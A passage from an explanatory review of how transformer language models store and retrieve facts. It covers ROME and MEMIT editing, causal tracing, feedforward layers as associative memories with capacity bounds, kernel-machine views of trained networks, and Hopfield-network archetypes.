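|---|---|---|---|
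| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, one edit by fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, one edit by ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits by ROME in turn | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits by MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains one layer on the new statement, also spreads the new answer to many similar subjects, while ROME mostly avoids this. After 10,000 ROME edits, the model scores close to chance on all three measures, which suggests that the edits have wrecked it. MEMIT does much better, but it also lowers accuracy on similar subjects by about ten points. In the larger GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.2% of cases after 10,000 MEMIT edits.

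Damage can also build up gradually. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made MEMIT edits to GPT-J one at a time and found that accuracy on similar subjects declined continuously. ROME showed the same decline and overwrote almost three times as many of its own earlier edits as MEMIT did. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula for s(c), since each edit slightly changes the output for every similar key, and these changes add up over thousands of edits.

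### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation that the middle feedforward layers store facts, because edits generalised best in about the same layers that causal tracing had picked out. But they compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the tracing and editing results fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

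Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT edits work well. Some seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The strength of the trace at layer 6 had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the success of edits there, and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, the correlation should be positive, because edits at a layer should work best for facts that tracing locates there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

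ROME may leave little variation for tracing to explain, since on average it achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and with other editing methods, including fine-tuning, where the choice of layer explained less of the variation. When they tried erasing or strengthening facts, tracing still explained little additional variation. It explained the most, about 3%, when the task was to force the right answer from the same kind of noisy prompt that tracing uses.

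Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some of them happen to do so. The earlier paper had made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. That conjecture makes it less surprising that traces and edits don't match, but it also undermines successful edits as evidence of where a fact was stored. If an edit works just as well in a layer that did not hold the old fact, its success shows only that later layers can use what the edit writes there.

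The way ROME finds its new value supports the same conclusion. It uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the later layers give the desired answer, without using information about how the old fact was stored. Any matrix can then store the key-value pair, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several of the matrices in Mamba, which is not a transformer. Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL at the editing software's default layer.

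### Grammar, synonyms and consequences

Niu and colleagues raise a different objection. They applied the method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar, and it worked there too. In BERT, one neuron in layer 9 was important for the plural words "these" and "those", and another in layer 10 for the singular "this" and "that" (counting layers from zero). Suppressing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "several" and "both", less likely before plural nouns, although the search had used only the four demonstratives. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with a plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

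As with facts, these edits changed probabilities but rarely reversed the model's choice. In four tests of agreement between determiners and nouns, accuracy fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. The neurons for grammar and for facts also lay in the same upper layers.

This is a problem for the view that knowledge neurons are special containers for facts, but less so for the view that feedforward layers store patterns of all kinds, as Geva's annotators found. A plural neuron that affects words outside the search also looks more like generalisation than a stored example.

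More seriously, a ROME edit can fail when the fact is reversed or reworded. After Niu and colleagues changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when given a sentence beginning with "Rome", it still called the city the capital of Italy. After they changed the person who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". The same happened in LLaMA-2 7B, a newer model with gated feedforward layers, where ROME always produced the new answer to the original prompt but did much worse on reversed facts and synonyms.

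The failure on reversed facts is weak evidence against storage in feedforward layers, because the original model may also store the two directions separately, as Meng and colleagues assume. The failure on "tooth pain" matters more, because the original model recommends a dentist for both "toothache" and "tooth pain", but the edit doesn't carry over to the synonym. The new pair's key is computed from "toothache", and "tooth pain" presumably gives coefficients too different to retrieve the pair.

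Editing a fact also often fails to update the facts that follow from it. Niu and colleagues describe an example from Yao and colleagues, who changed the university that the engineer Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say that Humphrey studied in Boston rather than Dublin. Editing methods succeeded in about 50% of such cases, compared with 90% when the test only rephrased the edited fact. A fact in a trained model is connected to many others, and writing one key-value pair does not update them.

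### A lookup without readable steps

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to go beyond locating facts and explain how neurons look them up. They studied a narrow case, how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They narrowed the lookup to a small part of the model. Two early attention layers bring the athlete's first name to the position of the surname, and feedforward layers 2 to 6 turn the sum of the two names into a vector from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport. These five layers gave the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes. Since the researchers took the layers from a pretrained model without training them for the task, this is strong evidence that feedforward layers can hold facts.

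The lookup is difficult because the layer receives the first name and surname added together. Suppose a neuron fires when its input score exceeds 1, and each name contributes part of the score. If the neuron fires for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the four names together contribute more than 2. The invented names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also score above 1 and make the neuron fire. Blending stored items gives a wrong answer here, because sharing a first name with a basketball player is almost no evidence of a person's sport.

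The simplest solution would be many neurons working in parallel, each recognising a different group of athletes, so that their mistakes cancel out. The Google DeepMind study found several reasons to reject this. Cutting the connections between the five layers hurt performance, which should not happen if each layer works directly from the names. Nine facts about Michael Jordan mostly depended on different neurons. Many of the neurons that contributed directly to the answer also relied on earlier layers to combine the first name with the surname. In the median case, only about 23% of the combined effect came from those neurons' own nonlinearity.

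The team next considered a two-stage process in which early layers scramble the sum, giving each full name a vector unrelated to all others, and later layers look up the scrambled version. If so, nobody should be able to read the sport from the early stage. But a linear classifier already reached about 50% accuracy on the sum of the two names, compared with 33% for guessing, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The feedforward layers did break up the linear structure of the names, so a mixture of scrambling and lookup remains possible. The team calls this mixed version extremely hard to falsify.

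The researchers did find one neuron, in layer 5, that separates baseball players from other athletes fairly well. Replacing its activation with an average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to the first word of "External Links" on Wikipedia pages, and the researchers could not break the rest of the lookup into steps they could describe.

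Nanda and colleagues argue that this should not be surprising. A network that adds two numbers has to compute intermediate results, such as carried digits, which researchers can look for. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help a network work out that George Brett played baseball, so a network that stores both facts has no useful intermediate result to compute. It only needs weights that give the right output for each name, and training can find a dense, irregular set as easily as a neat one.

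The argument explains why a lookup need not have readable steps, but it doesn't show that this one has none. A neuron for each athlete would be readable, though wasteful, and researchers can construct layers by hand that store random facts by a known scheme. The task is also not quite pure memorisation, because the classifier scored 50% on the raw names. Names therefore carry some information about the sport, perhaps because some surnames belong to a single famous athlete. Still, several months of work failed on this small task, which suggests that researchers will not find most stored facts as separate entries in individual neurons.

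### What "located in" can mean

Feedforward layers can hold a fact even though successfully editing it reveals little about where it is held. Suppose six layers each add 1 to the score of "basketball" after Michael Jordan's name, and "baseball" has a score of 3 from elsewhere. Removing any one layer leaves "basketball" ahead by 5 to 3, so no single layer seems necessary, but removing four puts "baseball" ahead by 3 to 2. An edit that adds 4 to "baseball" also changes the answer, by 7 to 6. This edit works equally well in a seventh layer that never contributed to "basketball", and it leaves all six original contributions in place.

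*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes factual recall in language models as similarly additive, with several independent mechanisms contributing to the right answer. Real layers also use one another's outputs, as the experiments on athletes show, so their contributions are harder to separate than in the example.

What it means to say that a fact is "located in" a layer depends largely on the test. Causal tracing finds where a vector carries information that the answer depends on, and editing finds where new weights can change the answer. Either can succeed at a layer whose original weights don't hold the fact. Removing the output of layers, or showing that a few layers alone are enough, gives better evidence about storage. In GPT-2 and Pythia, both of these kinds of experiment point to groups of early feedforward layers, though attention weights also hold some facts and seem to matter more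 in Qwen. It is well supported that early feedforward layers in the older models hold much of what the model has memorised about a subject, but claims that a particular neuron holds a particular fact mostly are not.

The editing experiments also suggest how such a memory generalises. A new key-value pair works in sentences that the researchers didn't use to write it, because the same name produces a similar key in a new context and the rest of the network can use the retrieved value. But it often fails for a synonym or a simple consequence, even where the original model handles both, so a single pair in one layer is not enough to reproduce what the original model does.

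## How many facts can a feedforward layer store, and how?

Thousands of edits gradually damage a model because each new key-value pair slightly changes the output for similar keys. The same interference limits how many facts a layer can hold. Researchers usually study this limit with arbitrary facts, such as random birthdays for invented people, because a model can only get these right by storing them. In these studies, a "key" is the input vector that identifies a fact, such as the vector for "France", not the weights of a neuron.

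### Storing many pairs in one matrix

The simplest memory of this kind is a single matrix. If vectors are columns, the outer product vkᵀ of a value v and a key k is a matrix that holds the product of every entry of v with every entry of k. To store F facts, one adds up their outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

Researchers call this a Hebbian memory, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. To read the memory, one multiplies W by a query q:

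Wq = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + … + (k_F·q)v_F

The output is a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If all the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the query k₁ returns exactly v₁. If other keys overlap with k₁, their values also contribute to the output.

This interference is often harmless, because a language model's top prediction is correct as long as the right answer gets the highest score. Suppose the key for France is (1, 0), the key for Italy is (0.6, 0.8), and the vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" are perpendicular and have length 1. The query for France returns the "Paris" vector plus 0.6 times the "Rome" vector, so "Paris" scores 1 and "Rome" scores 0.6. If we add the Italian region of Lazio, whose capital is also Rome, with the key (0.6, −0.8), the same query gives "Rome" a score of 1.2, and the memory returns the wrong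 capital for France.

### Nearly perpendicular keys

A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular keys, so a memory that needs perpendicular keys can hold only d facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that W can hold nearly d² facts if the keys and values point in random directions and no two keys share a value.

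Random directions work because they are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. For two random vectors of length 1 with 1,000 entries each, the dot product is typically about 0.03, positive or negative. Suppose W stores 10,000 pairs of such vectors. For a given query, each of the other pairs changes a wrong answer's score by the product of two such dot products, or about 0.001. These changes are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel and leave a total of about 0.1. The right answer scores about 1, while the highest score among all 100 million combinations of a query and a wrong answer should be only about 0.6. A matrix with 1,000 rows and columns can therefore hold ten times as many facts as perpendicular keys would allow.

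*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) puts the limit for the best possible matrix at F log F = d²/2, or about 46,000 facts for d = 1,000. It proves this for a simplified version of the problem that seems equally hard. An earlier version of *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) independently conjectured the same limit.

Feedforward layers benefit from near-perpendicularity too. A layer with m neurons has only m perpendicular activation patterns, but many more nearly perpendicular ones. It can store more facts than it has neurons if each fact uses many neurons and each neuron helps store many facts. For example, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, trained a single layer of 512 neurons to store who wrote each of 16,384 books, or 32 books per neuron, and it got 99.98% of them right.

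### The counting bound

The number of states a memory can be in limits how many facts it can store, however they are encoded. If each of F keys can have any of F values, there are F^F possible sets of facts, and a memory that can store any of them needs a different state for each. A memory with B bits has at most 2^B states, so B must be at least F log₂F.

A million facts need about 20 bits each (log₂F), or about 20 million bits in total, which takes about 10 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The layer with 16,384 books needs about 14 bits per book and has about 393,000 parameters, so it stores a little over half a bit per parameter.

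The bound applies only to arbitrary facts. A million regular past tenses would need far fewer bits, because one rule covers them all. The bound also leaves out the embeddings, and a model that learns its own embeddings may be able to store some of the information in them.

Nichani and colleagues also found that when the memory is too small to hold every fact, the lowest achievable loss depends on how often the left-out facts come up. The best strategy is therefore to store the most common facts and guess the rest.

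### Two bits per parameter

The figure of 2 bits comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on synthetic biographies. Each invented person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun gender, which the text expressed in varied sentences. These details contain about 47.6 bits of information per person, excluding the name.

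Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how much a model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the right answers. There were 300 possible universities. A model that gives them all the same probability has stored nothing about where a person studied. A model that gives the right one a probability of 1 has stored log₂300, or about 8.2 bits, and one that gives it a probability of one half has stored about 7.2 bits.

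One study trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures per fact, the figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter. After fine-tuning, the models could use the facts to answer questions, so they had not just memorised the wording.

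Junk text in the training data can also reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures. Adding a special token to the start of each useful text reduced this loss to a factor of two. The 2-bit figure is therefore a ceiling for well-trained models on clean data, and models trained on ordinary web text probably store rare facts much less efficiently.

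The models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, although a parameter usually takes up 16 bits of computer memory. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits barely affected the stored knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the 2-bit figure with a later estimate of 3.6 bits to give a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

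The 2-bit figure describes whole models, and models can reach it without feedforward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li removed all of these layers from some models, which still stored about 2 bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures. At 100 exposures, removing them lowered the figure by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers can evidently store facts just as compactly, although they seem to need more training.

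### Attention or feedforward weights

Nichani and colleagues explain how either attention or feedforward layers could store facts. In their synthetic task, a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", appear among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to give the answer. They proved that a transformer with one attention layer can solve this task in two ways.

In the first, the attention weights store the facts. They map "France" to the sum of all answers about France, including "Paris" and the name of its president, and "capital" to the sum of all capitals. Only "Paris" is in both sums, so it gets the highest score. In the second, attention adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the feedforward layer maps the result to "Paris". This is like the lookup of athletes' sports in Pythia, where the feedforward layers also received a sum of two names.

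The feedforward layer in this construction is an outer-product memory with better keys. Its first matrix is random, so no neuron is specific to any fact. The second matrix stores all the facts at once, and for an input x the layer returns approximately

(k₁·x)ᵖv₁ + (k₂·x)ᵖv₂ + … + (k_F·x)ᵖv_F

where p is a whole number that depends on the design. Raising the overlaps to a power suppresses the weak ones. With p = 2, an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01, while an exact match stays at 1.

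Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers on the task and found that the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total parameter count. On a set of 1,024 facts, models with fewer feedforward parameters and more attention parameters did equally well, as long as attention was large enough to find the subject and the relation. This agrees with the results on biographies, and it may help explain why some attention heads in GPT-2 store facts too.

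### More efficient constructions

The proof by Nichani and colleagues comes close to the counting bound only in a loose sense, because it allows about (log F)¹¹ times as many parameters as necessary. For a million facts, that factor is in the trillions. In practice, the construction needs far fewer parameters than the proof allows, but still far more than a trained layer.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, removed the extra factor by compressing the values. Storing F facts exactly by giving each its own neuron takes about dF parameters, or about 4 billion for a million facts in 4,096 dimensions. Their layer instead produces a short code for each value, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. A final matrix expands the code into a full vector that is inexact but close enough for the right answer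 to score highest. Dugan and colleagues choose the gate weights at random and find the rest of the code-producing weights by solving linear equations.

This layer needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than Nichani and colleagues' layer, but about 20 times as many as a layer trained by gradient descent. When Dugan and colleagues kept the overall design but trained both stages, the gap with the gradient-descent layer shrank to about 4 times.

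They also found that a layer can store many facts and still be hard for a transformer to use. One adjustment to the embeddings let the layer store more facts but made its output more sensitive to small changes in the input. Transformers then retrieved a smaller share of the stored facts.

### A layer that needs no training

Garcia and colleagues found a simpler construction, with the formula

FF(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

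This is a gated layer without the Swish function. The entries of A and G are random. Writing φ(x) for the list of activations Ax ⊙ Gx, the last matrix is

B = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + … + v_F φ(k_F)ᵀ

This is the original outer-product memory with activations in place of keys. The layer returns a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the input. The function that measures this similarity is called a kernel, and here it is approximately (kᵢ·x)². How many keys the layer can store is a separate question from what it returns for an input between two of them.

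To find the capacity, Garcia and colleagues calculated the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the closest wrong one. For keys and values in random directions, the margin is at least

1 − C√(F log F / md)

where C is a constant. The 1 is the contribution of the matching fact, and the second term is the interference from all the others. The margin stays positive if md grows in proportion to F log F. The layer has 3md parameters, so its parameter count grows at the same rate as the counting bound. The match is not quite exact in bits, because the proof needs slightly more precise parameters as the layer grows.

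Real embeddings are less evenly spread than random ones, which increases the interference. Correcting for activations that tend to occur together can reduce it, as ROME does by dividing by the matrix C in its formula. Garcia and colleagues also tested a version that adapts A and G to the facts with two rounds of least-squares fitting. It still needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent. The construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as this adapted version.

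### Inside a transformer block

In a transformer, a feedforward layer rarely receives an exact stored key, because attention mixes in information from other tokens. A tiny positive margin is enough to store a fact, but noise can easily make that margin negative. When Garcia and colleagues put trained layers of increasing width into a block, the layers stored all 2,048 facts at smaller widths than the whole block needed to recall them reliably. The block became reliable only once the margin was clearly above zero. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a summary of their work, Garcia, Liu and colleagues estimate that the tolerable noise is about √(d/(F log F)), so a layer of a given size tolerates less noise in its queries as it stores more facts.

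They then tested their own construction in a one-layer transformer. They inserted a feedforward layer that stored one set of facts, froze it, and trained the attention layer to find a key among irrelevant tokens. They then replaced the frozen layer with one that stored different facts. If the transformer still answered correctly, it had to be getting the facts from the feedforward layer. For sets of up to 8,192 facts, the least-squares version needed at most 3 times as many parameters as trained layers to answer every question correctly.

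To make this block, Garcia and colleagues took a standard one, removed the residual connection after attention and fixed two of the attention matrices, because otherwise attention stored some of the facts itself. When the model only had to recall the facts it had trained with, the same number of feedforward parameters was enough for 2 to 8 times as many facts. The test shows that a transformer can use a constructed memory, but also that an ordinary transformer would probably store some facts outside the feedforward layer.

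### Learning the facts from examples

Unlike a construction, which starts with a complete list of facts, a trained model has to learn them from text. Vural, Bietti and colleagues studied how this affects capacity in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026). In their synthetic task, only one token in a sequence determines the answer. They analysed the first few steps of gradient descent with random embeddings, which overlap.

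For short sequences, gradient descent reached nearly the best possible capacity with about as many examples as it takes to see every fact once. Long sequences required either more parameters or more examples, because the irrelevant tokens made it harder for attention to learn to select the relevant ones. In an attention-only model with very long sequences, doubling the number of facts required about 4 times as many parameters, or about 2.7 times as many when there were many more examples. These figures come from models with only 10 to 15% accuracy, but longer training brought the capacity close to the optimum. This fits the results on biographies, where models also stored less when they had fewer exposures or more junk data.

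### Do pretrained models store facts this way?

The constructions prove that a feedforward layer can store facts by similarity at close to the best possible rate, but not that pretrained models do so. Dugan and colleagues solve equations, Garcia and colleagues add up outer products, and a transformer without feedforward layers can use attention, yet all three approaches can store a number of facts roughly proportional to their parameters. We therefore can't tell which method a trained model uses from the fact that it scales the same way. Trained layers also need several times fewer parameters than the best construction, so they probably do something the construction does not.

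Garcia and colleagues also used inputs and outputs from a middle feedforward layer of Qwen3-0.6B as keys and values for their constructed layer. Its capacity still grew at the predicted rate. This is good evidence that the construction works with realistic vectors, but it doesn't show how Qwen's own weights store facts.

They also prove that any feedforward layer is exactly a Hebbian memory with a suitable kernel. The proof works for almost any sufficiently large set of inputs and uses the layer's own outputs as the stored values. So, like the earlier result by Irie and colleagues, it doesn't show what a trained layer has stored.

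## Does retrieval by similarity also interpolate between stored items?

A feedforward layer that stores facts also returns an output for any input that matches none of its stored keys. The layer that Garcia and colleagues constructed is useful for studying these outputs because all of its weights are known.

### The layer as a similarity-weighted sum

For a query q, the constructed layer returns Bφ(q), where φ(q) = Aq ⊙ Gq is the list of activations. B is the sum of the matrices vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ, so multiplying it by φ(q) gives

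FF(q) = v₁K(k₁, q) + v₂K(k₂, q) + … + v_F K(k_F, q), where K(k, q) = φ(k)·φ(q)

The kernel K is approximately a multiple of (k·q)² because Garcia and colleagues chose A and G at random. Each neuron adds (a·k)(a·q)(g·k)(g·q) to K, where a and g are its rows of A and G. For random a, the product (a·k)(a·q) averages to a multiple of k·q, and the same holds for g. Since a and g are independent, the full product averages to a multiple of (k·q)². A wide layer sums this product over many neurons, so K is close to its average.

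Statisticians use nearly the same formula in kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input by averaging known outputs, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one. Kernel regression divides by the sum of the weights to get a true average. The constructed layer omits this division, which changes the length of its output but not which answer scores highest. A softmax memory includes the division, so it performs kernel regression exactly, with e raised to the power k·q as its kernel.

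Garcia and colleagues estimated the noise limit, the farthest a query can be from a stored key and still retrieve the right fact, as √(d/(F log F)). For 10,000 facts with keys of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the limit is about 0.1, ignoring a constant factor, or an angle of about 6° between the query and the key. For 40,000 facts, it is about half that.

This limit allows for noise in the worst direction, and noise in a random direction usually does less harm. But random keys in 1,000 dimensions are about 90° apart, so the guarantee covers only a small region around each key, not the space between them.

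### A query between two keys

Suppose a layer stores two facts with perpendicular keys of length 1 and values v₁ and v₂, and the kernel is (k·q)². For a query of length 1 at an angle θ from the first key toward the second, the layer gives v₁ a weight of cos²θ and v₂ a weight of sin²θ. At 30°, it returns 0.75v₁ + 0.25v₂.

A sharper kernel gives the closer key a larger share of the weight. With (k·q)⁸, the weights at 30° are about 0.316 and 0.004. The first value then has 98.8% of the total weight, so the output is almost exactly a scaled copy of v₁.

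If v₁ and v₂ are the only possible answers, the closer key's value gets the higher score with either kernel, and the top answer switches at 45°. The layer's top answer then matches that of a lookup table that returns the nearest key's value.

Now let v₁ and v₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and add a third possible answer halfway between them, (v₁ + v₂)/√2. No stored fact has this answer. With the square, v₁ scores cos²θ, v₂ scores sin²θ, and the third answer always scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, so it has the highest score for all queries between about 33° and 57°. With the eighth power, this range narrows to between about 42° and 48°. At 40°, for example, the square gives the third answer, while the eighth power still gives v₁.

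The sharpness of the kernel therefore determines how much a memory blends its items rather than looking up a single one. Whether the blend is useful depends on the output space. If v₁ is "red", v₂ is "blue" and the vector halfway between them is "purple", a query about a mixture of the two paints can get a sensible answer that was never stored. But if v₁ is "Paris" and v₂ is "Rome", there is no reason why a capital should lie halfway between them, and if an unrelated word's vector happens to be there, the output will be that word.

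A blend of next-token predictions can be useful even when no single token is intermediate between the predicted ones. If one stored context favours "tea" and another favours "coffee", a query between them raises the probability of both words, which is a reasonable prediction for an ambiguous sentence. For a question with one right answer, such as the capital of a country, the blend only shows uncertainty.

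### What trained layers retrieve

Garcia and colleagues designed their layer as a similarity memory, but Irie and colleagues studied networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. They expressed a trained linear layer as a memory with training inputs as keys and error signals as values, which is a kernel memory with K(k, q) = k·q. They recorded every input to every layer during training, so they could see which training examples a new input matched.

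The researchers first trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. It got 97% of the test images right, and its memory form held 384,000 entries per layer, one for each time it had seen an image. For each test image, they added up the weights on the training images of each digit. When the network was right, the digit with the largest total matched its answer 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. When the network was wrong, the largest total in the last layer matched its mistaken answer in 60% of cases and the true digit in 21%. The totals therefore reflect how the network behaves as well as which digit the image shows.

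The closest individual matches were less reliable. For one image of a 6, some training images of zeros matched at least as strongly as any of the sixes, but the sixes had the largest total. The network's answer therefore followed the combined weight of many examples rather than the nearest one, which looks more like blending than lookup.

This evidence is limited because the totals leave out the error signals, which are the values in this memory. A network that classifies digits well probably gives similar internal vectors to images of the same digit, so we would expect high totals for the right digit however the network reaches its answer.

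Irie and colleagues also trained a network on digits and then on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images that uses the same ten labels. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In the memory form, all the digit examples remain, but the clothing examples compete with them. The network classified a clear image of a 1 as a 3, apparently because the image also matched pictures of dresses, which have the label 3. A memory can fail even though every item is still stored, because its kernel does not separate the right items from the wrong ones.

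The text experiment used a small recurrent language model rather than a transformer. For a phrase about a warship's "principal role", the strongest matches were similarly worded passages about other warships' weapons. They did not include a sentence about the singer Nina Simone that had much the same structure as the phrase. The matches evidently reflect both topic and grammar. But the researchers acknowledge that the method shows which examples a layer combines, not how the combination becomes a meaningful output.

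### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) makes a broader claim about the output of the whole network, not just one layer. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with every training example and adding up the results, and Domingos describes it as a method that "simply memorizes the data". If trained networks are equivalent to kernel machines, they would seem to be memories too.

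The proof follows the network's output during training. For an input x, the gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output f(x) would change if each weight increased slightly. A training step on the example xₙ moves the weights along ∇f(xₙ), in proportion to the current error on that example. The step changes the output for x to the extent that the same weights matter for both inputs, which the dot product of the two gradients measures:

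Kₜ(x, xₙ) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xₙ)

The subscript t is there because the gradients change during training. Adding up all the changes, in the limit of very small steps and with half the squared error as the loss, gives

f(x) after training = f(x) before training + (1/N) Σₙ ∫ (yₙ − fₜ(xₙ)) Kₜ(x, xₙ) dt

where N is the number of training examples, yₙ is the right answer for xₙ, and fₜ(xₙ) is the network's answer at time t. The final prediction is therefore exactly the initial one plus a sum over training examples, in which each example counts more if its gradients resembled those of the new input while the network was still getting it wrong.

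The main objection is that the kernel depends on the path that training took. In an ordinary kernel machine, the researcher chooses the kernel in advance, and training finds one fixed coefficient for each example. In this formula, the kernel changes as the network learns. One can collect the changes into a single "path kernel", but then the coefficients differ for every new input, which Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find difficult to interpret. They point out that the proof really shows that the network's rate of change at each moment is a kernel machine.

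This matters because the changing kernel can contain everything interesting the network has learned. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, note that networks of realistic size far outperform comparable machines with a fixed random kernel. They also show in small experiments that members of the same class gradually become similar under the kernel. A network that has learned which inputs belong together has done more than store examples, even if one can write its answer as a sum over them.

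A small model shows that the formula also covers rules. Suppose f(x) = wx, where w starts at zero and is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 2. The gradient of f(x) with respect to w is x, so the similarity between any input x and the training example is also x. The errors during training add up to 2, and the formula gives f(x) = 2x. For x = 1,000 the model outputs 2,000, which is correct if the rule is doubling, even though the only training example is far away. It is formally correct to describe this model as a kernel machine that retrieves one stored error and multiplies it by a "similarity" of 1,000, but few people would call it a memory.

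Courtois and colleagues also tested larger networks. On simple tasks, the networks learned the right function, and the kernel helped explain how. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the network failed on shapes that differed too much from those in training. The theorem applies equally to the successes and failures, so it does not distinguish networks that memorise from networks that generalise.

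Guo and colleagues have extended the theorem from very small steps to training methods used in practice, including Adam. For these methods, the kernel formula describes the network's average output over random choices of training batches, with an error proportional to the step size. The proof requires smooth activation functions, so it covers Swish but not ReLU. Guo and colleagues describe learning as "feature-space memory", in which the network retrieves training information according to features shaped by training. This seems a fairer summary than "simply memorizes" because it leaves open how much the features contribute.

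### Patterns that nobody stored

In the example with two keys, a blend is useful only if the output space already has a suitable answer between the two stored ones. Hopfield networks, an older type of associative memory, can create new stable answers from the patterns they store.

A Hopfield network has N units, each with a state of +1 or −1. To store the patterns ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, one adds up the outer product of each pattern with itself. Given a state s, the network changes each unit to the sign of the corresponding entry in

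ξ₁(ξ₁·s) + ξ₂(ξ₂·s) + …

and repeats this until nothing changes. Each update is a similarity-weighted sum in which the patterns serve as both keys and values, and the result becomes the next query. The final state is called an attractor. With up to about 0.138N random patterns, the network has an attractor at or very near each of them. Other attractors, known as spurious states, arise from mixtures of patterns, and for ordinary storage they are a nuisance.

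In *The emergence of a concept in shallow neural networks* (2021), Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues gave such a network only noisy copies of hidden patterns, which they call archetypes. With few copies, the network stored each one separately. With more, attractors appeared near the archetypes, and eventually each archetype's copies merged into a single attractor at the archetype itself, which the network had never received. The network needed more copies when they were noisier. A restricted Boltzmann machine, a small trained network with two layers, switched from copies to archetypes at the same number of copies.

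A calculation with one archetype shows why this happens. Suppose each copy is the archetype with 20% of its units flipped at random. The overlap of two patterns is the share of units on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The archetype then has an overlap of 0.6 with every copy, while two copies have an overlap of 0.36 with each other. A Hopfield network tends towards states whose squared overlaps with the stored patterns have a large sum. For three copies, this sum is 1.08 at the archetype and about 1.26 at any of the copies, because a copy's overlap with itself is 1. For four copies, it is 1.44 at the archetype and about 1.39 at a copy, so the archetype now has the larger sum.

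With the eighth power instead of the square, it takes 61 copies for the archetype to overtake the individual examples. A sharper kernel favours individual examples up to a larger number of copies, just as it kept the blend from winning in the two-key case.

Extra capacity can also favour memorisation. In *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks*, Abudy, Lan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on noisy 9-by-9 images of digits. Networks with one memory slot per training image stored the noisy images almost exactly, while those with only one slot per distinct digit learned patterns close to the clean digits. The researchers then let the number of slots vary and minimised the total length of two descriptions, one of the memories and one of how each image differs from its closest memory. In most cases this gave the right number of slots and nearly the right images.

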